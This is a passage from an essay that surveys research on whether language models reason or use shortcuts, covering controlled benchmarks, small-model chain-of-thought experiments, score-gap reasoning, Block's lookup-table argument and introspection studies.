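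Training on the letters A to M and testing on N to Z has a similar problem. A person can apply F1 to N by counting along the alphabet, but to a model trained from scratch, the letters are 26 unrelated symbols. The format test is also hard to interpret, because the rules don't define the result of moving an unknown symbol 13 places along the alphabet.

The missing pair in the table's second row is a fairer test because the training data included everything the model needed. But the rule "after starting with F1, apply F2" fits every training example as well as the intended rule does. Similarly, BERT's training data rarely contradicted the lexical overlap shortcut. The model's failure shows that it learned the narrower rule from three pairs of operations, but a model trained on more varied data might not.

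Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. In simplified form, it says:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error

The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, B is its largest possible value, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test data. The theorem limits how badly a model can do, but it doesn't predict failure. If no test question could occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so in this case the theorem can't be used to predict whether the model will succeed.

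### School mathematics from a generator

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on generated problems and found that they generalised to questions whose structure did not match any training example. Their problem generator first selects objects and arranges them in layers, such as habitats, animals and organs. It then randomly sets how the quantities depend on one another, writes one sentence for each stated quantity and shuffles the sentences.

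*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which used the same generator, gives a short example. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a salt marsh, and each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
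|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The generator keeps the numbers small by replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16. The solution has five operations and does not involve the walruses. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to work out that ilea and salivary glands are both organs.

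Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template by removing its numbers and names. A fixed formula, called a hash, assigned each template a number from 0 to 22. They trained the model on problems whose templates were numbered 0 to 16 and tested it on the rest, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem. There are at least 7 billion templates for problems with 15 operations, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to memorise.

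The main model trained on problems with up to 15 operations. It solved 99.3% of new problems with 15 operations, 92.0% with 20 and 77.9% with 23. Changing the names or numbers in a 23-operation problem can't turn it into one of the training problems, so the model's accuracy on these problems is good evidence of reasoning by the working definition. But the test uses the same sentence patterns and lists of names as the training data, so it checks whether the model can handle new structures but not unfamiliar wording.

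### Knowing which quantities matter

The model's solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. Ye and colleagues probed its activations to test whether it had identified the necessary quantities before it began to write. Hsu and colleagues later probed the activations of larger models.

They froze the trained model, added the name of a quantity to the end of the problem and trained a probe to answer a question about it. The probe could also slightly adjust how the model represented its input. There were six questions:

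- Is this quantity necessary for the answer?
- Does it depend on a certain other quantity?
- Has the solution already computed it?
- What is its value?
- Could the next sentence compute it?
- Could the next sentence compute it, and is it also necessary?

Ye and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained model to check that the probes were not computing the answers themselves. The probes were much more accurate on the trained model. On problems with 15 operations, the probe predicted whether a quantity was necessary with 99.8% accuracy before the model had written any of the solution.

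A harder test kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, which changed which quantities were necessary. The probe was still right 93% to 96% of the time. When the model computed an unnecessary quantity in these problems, the probe had wrongly marked it as necessary more than half the time. The model's extra steps therefore often matched a mistake that was detectable before it began to write, as one would expect if the model used the information the probe reads to plan.

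The activations also showed which quantities depended on which others, even before the model reached the question. The training solutions never listed these dependencies, and the model could have reproduced those solutions without working out the irrelevant dependencies.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a model of similar size and got lower scores on long problems. Their model correctly answered 98.8% of problems with 15 operations and 58.0% of those with 23. They also checked every written step and found that 0.5% of the correct answers at 15 operations followed an invalid solution, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations. Just over half of those invalid solutions at 23 operations contained no error in form or arithmetic. Their mistakes, such as using the wrong quantity in a step, could be found only by comparing the solution with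 the problem.

They then trained other models on damaged solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Solutions in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
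| Copied from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on other problems' solutions learned to write irrelevant steps followed by the right answer, mostly on short problems. It must have solved those without relying on the content of the steps. On long problems, models did much better than guessing only when trained on mostly intact solutions. The written steps therefore help, but they don't reliably show how the model reached its answer.

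Puduppully and colleagues also question whether short solutions show planning. Ye and colleagues' training solutions were all as short as possible, so the model may have copied that style. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% before.

The training questions are also always about the last quantity in the chain, so a model could seem to choose only the necessary steps just by working toward the end. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by asking about an earlier quantity. Among correctly answered problems with many irrelevant sentences, the share whose solutions included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led toward the end of the chain.

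They conclude that the solutions are short because of how the questions are posed. I think their result also supports Ye and colleagues, because about 90% of the solutions still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed. A model that always worked toward the end would have included such steps far more often.

### Why the conclusions differ

The difference in model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that we can't learn much about reasoning from a model with only about 600,000 parameters. But Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters, many times the size of Ye and colleagues' models.

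The number of layers matters more in the school problems. Among models trained on up to 21 operations, one with 4 wide layers solved 27.3% of problems with 32 operations, while a smaller one with 20 narrow layers solved 87.4%. But Zhao and colleagues' largest models had 26 layers, so having too few layers can't explain their failures either.

The variety of the training data is a better explanation. If every training string has four letters and every instruction has two operations, a model can fit the data with the rules "write four letters" and "do two steps". Those rules fail when the training problems have one to 15 operations and billions of different structures. Zhao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Their models did better on new string lengths when the researchers packed the training text in a way that varied its length. The models also quickly learned a pair of operations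 missing from their original training when it made up about 0.015% of additional training data.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, provide the closest comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing a string or removing repeated symbols. One operation appeared only in single-step examples, while the others also appeared in chains of three or five steps. The model then had to use all five in longer chains. Depending on which operation they held back from the training chains, it solved 94% to 99.5% of three-step problems and 67% to 87% of nine-step problems. Without a chain of thought, it solved less than 10% of the nine-step problems.

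Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, scored 0.01% on its missing pair. Its failure therefore probably comes from its training examples or their format. In Liang and colleagues' format, each step restated the current string and the remaining operations. When they removed this information, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Their model may also have learned about reversing strings in pretraining, so the overlap with its training data is again only partly known.

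Liang and colleagues also prove that, if the individual steps resemble those in training, the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of its steps' errors. The constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. A new combination can therefore be easy for a model that has mastered each step.

Other small models have generalised much further beyond their training examples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), models trained on 5-step chains were nearly perfect on chains of up to 160 steps for one type of task. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a model that was trained with rewards on problems of at most 4 steps and generalised to more complex ones. These results contradict the general claim that chains of thought fail outside the training data, but not the finding that they fail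 after very narrow training.

"New" also means different things in the two original studies. Ye and colleagues combined familiar steps into longer and differently arranged problems. Zhao and colleagues sometimes did something similar, but they also introduced symbols that were absent from the model's training data.

### From small models to frontier models

Zhao and colleagues believe that their conclusions extend to large pretrained models, although they concede that this is hard to test precisely because the training data are secret. Their results from fine-tuned models support this only weakly, because fine-tuning on one narrow format can teach even a capable model to follow that format rigidly. Frontier models learn from far more varied data, so in this respect they are closer to Ye and colleagues' models.

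Goedecke argues that the letter task is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a mistaken one. Under the working definition, following a procedure correctly on new material does count as reasoning. But the objection is a good reason not to generalise from this task to frontier models, which often try several approaches in their chains of thought. Ye and colleagues' problems require some choice about what to compute, but they also have a fixed format and don't require backtracking.

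Some evidence suggests that the school-mathematics results carry over to ordinary training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining data with problems of at most 10 operations from Ye and colleagues. The model also solved some longer problems, though it was less accurate than the specialised models. It is still far smaller than a frontier model.

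Ye and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to frontier models, as do Puduppully and colleagues. Their experiments do show that learning to predict the next token can produce either a general procedure or a rigid habit, depending on the training examples. Testing a frontier model directly gives better evidence about it. Corrêa and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved most of their newly generated planning problems with every name replaced.

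## What the experiments share and how to read a change in score

Most of these experiments weaken one link between the question and the answer, or between the test and the training data, and measure how much of a model's accuracy remains. They differ in how much harder the change made the problem and in how well the researchers could show that its solution stayed the same.

| Experiment | Overlap reduced | Evidence that the solution still worked | Difficulty the change may have added | People tested | Newest models |
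|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, HANS | Shared words kept but made misleading | Trained linguists got 97% right | Unusual sentences | Yes | Early models only; BERT near chance before extra training |
| Lampinen and colleagues, Poddar and colleagues, syllogisms | Belief set against logic | Same logical form | Odd-sounding conclusions | Yes, by Lampinen and colleagues | Gap under 2 points for the best models of 2025 |
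| Modarressi and colleagues, NoLiMa | Shared words removed, associations left | Models solved the same items in short texts | Long texts | No | GPT-5 at 94% or more on an adapted version |
| Liu and colleagues, personality | Information about each person limited, similar wording left | No altered version | Not applicable | 816 people supplied the answers | Models of 2025 matched the human pattern but exaggerated it |
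| Corrêa and colleagues, planning | Meaningful names replaced | A program checked every plan | Random strings to keep track of | No | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks |
| Khouja and colleagues, language puzzles | Familiar spelling replaced | Two Olympiad medallists checked a sample | Unfamiliar spelling | Yes, in a randomised trial | Best scores fell from about 59% to 48% |
| Lewis and Mitchell, letter strings | Familiar alphabet reordered | Same rule applies | Finding positions in a new alphabet | Yes | Nothing newer than GPT-4 |
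| Fascendini and colleagues, riddles | Remembered answer made wrong | People did better on the altered riddles | Little, judging by people | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 35% |
| Singh and colleagues, word problems | Familiar story replaced | Human reviewers, who missed some faults | Indirect wording | No | GPT-5.1 lost about 3 points without the filter |
| Ye and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, small models | Test structures absent from training | A program computed the answers | Longer problems, undefined symbols | No | No frontier models |

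The planning test has the strictest check on its answers, a program that confirms whether a plan works. But neither that program nor a comparison with classical planners can measure how much harder random strings are to read. The personality study has no altered version to produce a score gap, so its conclusion depends on the comparison with a similarity baseline.

### A simple model of the score gap

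Suppose a language model solves a share r of the original items by reasoning, and a shortcut gives it the right answer on a share s of the rest. Its score is

score = r + (1 − r)s

With r = 0.40 and s = 0.50, the model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly by reasoning and gets 30 of the other 60 right through the shortcut, so it scores 0.70. An ideal control would remove only the shortcut. The score would then fall to 0.40, and the drop of 0.30 would equal the shortcut's contribution.

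Now suppose the control removes the shortcut but also makes the model miss 10% of the items it had solved by reasoning, perhaps because the new names are hard to keep apart. The score is then 0.36, and the gap of 0.34 overstates the shortcut's contribution. Alternatively, the model may still solve all of those items by reasoning, but also have a weaker shortcut that works on 20% of the remaining items. The score is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.52, and treating it as the share solved by reasoning overestimates that share by 12 points.

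We can't distinguish between such cases using the two scores alone. The next table describes four imaginary models that all score 70% on the original items and 52% on the controlled ones.

| Solved by reasoning at first | Rest solved by shortcut at first | Reasoned answers lost | Rest solved by shortcut afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | – | 52% |
| 40% | 50% | None | 20% |
| 52% | 37.5% | None | 0% |
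| 70% | 0% | 26% | 0% |

The model in the top row never reasons, while the one in the bottom row gets every right answer by reasoning.

The formula assumes that each right answer comes from one route or the other, but a model can use both. It might recognise a disguised domain, recall a method for it and apply that method step by step to new facts. One route can also interfere with the other, as when a model gives the remembered answer to an altered riddle instead of one it could have worked out. This would count as lost reasoning under the formula, even though the altered riddle is no harder.

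It also assumes that a model doesn't reason more when a shortcut disappears. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may also be able to add up seven eights. Without the memory, they would get the same score, even though they had been relying on it to answer. A score gap therefore measures how far a model depends on a shortcut, which can be less than how often it uses one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the familiar names were removed from its planning tasks, so it may have made up for a lost shortcut in this way.

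### Why a drop does not rule out reasoning

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes the usual argument that if a model truly understands concepts and how to manipulate them, it should withstand surface changes. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this kind of argument the robustness strategy. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor reasonably begins to suspect cheating or memorised answers.

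Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such a failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against other explanations. They distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, without direct access to its letters. They liken this to a problem of perception.

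A change to the input can also damage the reasoning itself, which appears in the formula as a loss of reasoned answers. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a judge model to rate other models' written reasoning, and the ratings fell when the prompts were altered. Writing out the reasoning protected accuracy mainly when the alteration had not damaged that reasoning. The ratings may be unreliable, because Khouja and colleagues tried using language models to find errors in puzzle solutions and gave up when the models missed real errors and reported false ones.

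Altering a question sometimes changes its correct answer. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) describes a method for adding distracting material to multiple-choice questions. Five students checked 200 altered questions from each of four tests. They judged that the answer was unchanged in 99% of the questions from one test but only 91% of those from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. If the students were right, a perfect solver could lose up to 9 points on CommonsenseQA because of faulty questions.

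### Why a stable score does not establish reasoning

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which BERT had learned its shortcuts, and checked whether models could still solve the problems. "The doctor paid the actor" would become "The paid the". Readers often can't tell whether one such sentence follows from another.

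MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. To allow for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

RoBERTa, an early pretrained model trained on MNLI, scored 87.8% on the original pairs. Without nouns, it kept 72% of its advantage, or an accuracy of about 73%. Seven large language models, answering without reasoning first, kept 36% to 70% of theirs. On ANLI, a similar test whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same seven kept only 14% to 29%.

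Memorisation does not seem to explain the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of one family of models and found far more of ANLI's source texts than of MNLI's, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. Models' scores also fell at least as much on pairs whose first sentence was in that data as on other pairs.

The researchers then built 368 new pairs from text published after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen it. In some pairs, the second sentence followed MNLI's style, which tends to give away the answer through words such as "not". In others, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues of this kind. Without nouns, all eight language models in the study kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When the researchers instead deleted the small grammatical words and kept the nouns and verbs, this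 difference reversed.

The reversal is strong evidence that the models' stability came from leftover cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such stability is better evidence about the test than about the model. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but they tested it on only 400 items from each.

The same study shows how raw accuracy can exaggerate a loss. On MNLI pairs without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer 87% of the time, up from 52%. It kept only 22% of its advantage in raw accuracy, but 49% after the researchers corrected for this preference for one answer. Because of the preference, raw accuracy didn't reflect all the information the model could still use.

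### Checks that narrow the explanations

Deleting the information a solver needs can give a direct estimate of the shortcut. If the deletion makes reasoning impossible and leaves the shortcut as strong as before, the new score is s. In the earlier example it would be 0.50, and the share solved by reasoning follows from the formula:

r = (score − s) / (1 − s) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

This works only if the shortcut works as well on the items the model can solve by reasoning as on the other items. The deletion also has to affect the questions being scored. Majmudar and Filatova recorded which questions in each language puzzle depend on the example they removed, so researchers could calculate the score for those questions alone.

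Other checks separate a lost shortcut from added difficulty.

- **Put the cue back.** When Modarressi and colleagues did this, accuracy recovered, so the length of the text alone could not explain the failures.
- **Keep the structure identical.** *SynthWorlds* presents two collections of text with the same network of connections. One describes the real world, while the other describes an invented world in which a model's factual knowledge is useless. This controls the complexity of the reasoning, though invented names may still be harder to remember.
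- **Separate the new task from the old one.** Obadinma and Zhu had models translate misleading names before planning, and much of the lost accuracy returned.
- **Check and grade the changes.** *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts a reworded problem only if the numbers and the answer stay the same and the problem passes a validity check. It also makes each type of change in several degrees of severity, which can show whether a model fails gradually or all at once.
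- **Examine the wrong answers.** A shortcut often predicts a particular mistake, such as answering an altered riddle as if it were still a trick. Difficulty alone should produce more varied mistakes.

The last check needs no new items, and it provided some of the clearest evidence in the riddle and HANS experiments.

### What human scores can measure

A trial with people can estimate how much harder a change makes the problem, but applying the estimate to models requires another assumption. In the trial by Khouja and colleagues, re-spelling lowered people's scores by 5.7 points, or about 26% of their right answers. The best models fell from about 59% to 48% on the full benchmark. If unfamiliar spelling lowers every solver's score by the same number of points, it would have lowered the models' score to about 53%, leaving 5 points to be explained by lost knowledge of the languages. If it removes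 the same fraction of every solver's right answers, it would have lowered the models' score to about 43%, a larger drop than the one observed.

The formula for the score gap treats losses as fractions, but the trial does not show whether this assumption is right. The human estimate is imprecise, but it shows that added difficulty could account for much of the gap.

Comparing people and models item by item avoids some of this problem. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for models that process images, gave 30 adults the same 60 items and scored them by the same rules as the models. It classed an item as easy for people if at least 80% of the adults solved it, and as hard if fewer than 70% did. Researchers can then identify items that are easy for people but hard for models. The conditions still matter, because the participants could not make scratch drawings, whereas a model that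 writes a chain of thought can record intermediate steps.

People tested for comparison should also lack the shortcut under study. Khouja and colleagues recruited people who spoke only English, so losing the benefit of knowing the puzzle's language could not explain most of their drop in score. But on syllogisms, people and models both do worse when logic conflicts with belief. Subtracting the human drop from the models' drop would hide the models' belief bias, even though it had affected their answers.

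### If people match patterns too

Studdiford and Lupyan tested how far people and models share such weaknesses in everyday reasoning. They wrote 433 short problems about objects, actions and directions, each with two possible answers. In the main experiment, 142 people answered 55 problems each and averaged 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tested 46 language models.

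People and models tended to struggle with the same types of problem. Gemma 4 12B matched the human results best, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 groups of problems. It was less accurate than people, at 61%. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate, at 87% and 90%, but their errors resembled human errors less closely.

Studdiford and Lupyan see these similarities as evidence that people and models share a mechanism. One set of problems changed only a detail that shouldn't matter. In one problem, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The official answer is colder, and 79% of people chose it. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% chose colder.

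Almost everyone disagreed with the official answer to the stew question, but they probably understand heat. The problem may be the wording, since a reader may assume that the story mentions the stove because Ali is using it to heat the stew. The result still shows that content affects how people interpret a story, though it is weaker evidence that they fail to apply a rule they know.

The compass problems, such as the pair about Chicago and the painting, are less ambiguous. People scored 64% with distant landmarks and 58% with nearby objects. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and both scores are low, so much of the difficulty seems common to compass problems in general.

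To rule out inattention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of people and later in the session repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People often made the same mistakes again and even justified them. The researchers report that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.84 times as likely. This figure is hard to interpret because they describe repeating only the questions that people got wrong, which would leave no correct first answers for comparison.

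As with syllogisms, people and models may make similar errors for different reasons, and some problems may be hard for any solver. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for simple measures of how common the wording was, and the similarity remained. They also intervened inside the models to look for the cause, which they could not do with people.

Lampinen and colleagues' reply about content effects also applies to these errors. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly note that people commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, yet psychologists do not conclude that people cannot judge probabilities. The formula for the score gap can also describe people, who reach some answers by reasoning and others by shortcuts.

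Studdiford and Lupyan note that people often solve formal problems with the help of diagrams or pen and paper. A chain of thought can help a model in a similar way, and so can code, which helped GPT-4 count in letter-string problems. If a person may not take notes but a model can write thousands of tokens, comparing their scores measures the aids available to them as well as their ability.

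## What answers alone cannot show

A controlled test can make one explanation of a right answer less likely, but researchers still see only answers. The philosopher Ned Block argued that no set of answers, however large, could guarantee that intelligence produced them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) criticises the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This view is based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, whether or not one is clever.

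Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's replies make sense, all written down by a team of programmers. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought up every reply in advance.

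Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The moves are brilliant, but we can't judge the man's skill from them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, though he allows that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be just as intelligent.

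A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the example and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process. If that is right, a thorough enough test could reveal this lack without anyone examining how the machine works.

### The size of the table

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block works through the numbers himself. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

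(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A smaller machine would store only one reply to each sequence of remarks the judge might make. With 50 remarks from the judge, it would still need about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe. Specifying one of 10¹⁵ sentences takes about 50 bits, so a table for eight remarks would need 50 × 10¹²⁰ = 5 × 10¹²¹ bits and would just fit. A ninth remark would multiply its size by 10¹⁵.

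Language models are far too small to store one reply to each possible opening remark. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The replies would take 5 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 3,000 times as much.

Block responds that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. A defender of the claim could add that the replies must come from a process that doesn't need impossible amounts of memory or time, but the defender would then be conceding Block's point by setting a condition on the internal process.

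His argument therefore still shows that right answers don't logically imply any particular process, but they are much stronger practical evidence once the table is ruled out. Aaronson describes a common reply to such thought experiments, that a compact program could hold a conversation only if it contained abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. He finds the reply interesting but declines to conclude that such a program would be conscious.

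Compact programs can also be shallow. Block mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which had about 200 lines of code. Given the sentence "My father is afraid of everybody", it would pick out the word "father" and return a question about what else came to mind about him. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely anyone who deliberately tested it. The lexical overlap shortcut that HANS exposed is even simpler. The size argument rules out a complete table of answers, but not shortcuts like these, which work on some questions and fail on others.

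### Failure without inability

Wrong answers can mislead too, because a system's performance can fall short of its competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes this distinction from linguistics and illustrates it with infants and a chimpanzee.

Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They probably drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Removing an obstacle can also give evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

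Firestone suggests three ways of making comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, the changes needed to fool it made the cat look like a dog to people as well.
- Give people the machine's limits. Programs label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the program's list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
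- Adapt the task to each. People's recognition of an object collapses when a cropped picture of it shrinks below a certain size. Programs seemed not to share this sharp drop, but they did once researchers used crops chosen for the programs.

Some failures remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched but stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no superficial obstacle that could explain this failure.

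In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom question its failures. In one comparison they discuss, people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, models did at least as well as people. In a second comparison, models often judged grammar better when researchers compared the probabilities a model gave two sentences than when they asked it which sentence was better.

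The distinction can be misused, because a researcher can blame any failure on some unknown obstacle. To support that explanation, the researcher has to identify the obstacle, remove it and test the model again, as Webb and colleagues did when they let GPT-4 use code to count.

### Models that seem to report their own states

Recent research on introspection, a system's access to its own internal states, has faced the problem that a model can succeed at a task without having the ability the task is meant to test. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B read sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect wrongdoing from the model's activations and used its scores to sort the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model examples labelled by group and asked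 it to label new sentences. It did well, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noticed that the labels largely follow the meaning of the sentences, so a model could get them right by working out that one group contains the wrongdoing. To remove this cue, they shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the classifier. The classifier's scores then no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, but they still came from the model's activations, so a model with access to its activations could in principle predict them. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

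In another version of the task, the labels came from the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel compared the model with an input-only baseline, which received only the embeddings of the words before the model had processed them in context. The baseline did as well as the model or better when given the same number of examples.

They found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs. A prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict, on a three-grade scale, how strongly its activations favoured Paris or Rome. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, while a baseline given only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50% to 57% of the time. The comparison favours the baseline, which learned from 450 examples while the models had 30 in their prompts, but it still shows that much of the answer can be predicted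 from the names alone.

The models that failed on shuffled labels may still have access to their activations. An arbitrary pattern in thousands of activations may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples. The researchers claim only that the earlier successes did not demonstrate access.

### A prompt that imitates an intervention

In 2025, Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested Claude on a question whose answer could not be inferred from the text. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether Claude detected an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms. But every trial was either normal or altered, so Claude could have answered correctly by detecting that something was unusual, without identifying it as a change to its activations.

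Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added what they call a gaslight condition. They wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, but did not change its activations. When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of the gaslight trials.

"Injected" may be a reasonable answer to such a prompt if there is no better one, so the researchers offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B gave each answer, in percent, under one of the two wordings they tried.

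| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

Llama reported that something was wrong in 78% of the injection trials and 34% of the normal ones, but it attributed the problem to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. It showed some ability to tell the two apart. When it reported interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. This difference is small, given how much the results varied between concepts and that the researchers had picked the injection settings at which each model did best.

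Even a perfect score would not convince Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel that a model introspects. They define introspection as having an internal state that represents something about another of the model's states. Suppose injections make activations unusually large, and a model has learned to write "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, but they would come from a simple threshold check. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel mention a model that other researchers trained to detect injections, which caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms, but this kind of training may only teach a model such a check.

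Better evidence would come from cases where activation size doesn't indicate whether there was an injection, such as large activations without an injection and injections that leave the size unchanged. Evidence that the model uses the same information elsewhere, for example to express doubt about an answer, would also help. The researchers admit that they have no direct test and think the question will ultimately require evidence about the model's internal organisation. Reasoning in the sense used here requires less, because a model can follow steps that work on new content without representing those steps to itself.

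### Problems with no answer to recall

In the introspection tests, the text contained more of the answer than the researchers had realised. An unsolved problem avoids at least one version of this difficulty, because its solution can't be in the training data.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Other grids do better, and mathematicians came to believe that the best of them were essentially optimal. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of unit-distance pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that ε can exceed 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America.

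The Jacobian conjecture states that if a map defined by polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had helped find a counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

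These results rule out recall of the answer. The unit distance problem is an especially good test because the prevailing belief was wrong. A model that repeated what mathematicians had written would have defended the conjecture, much as a model that recalls the answer to a familiar riddle gets an altered version wrong. Guessing can't explain the result either, because a guess that the conjecture is false could easily be right but would not come with a valid proof.

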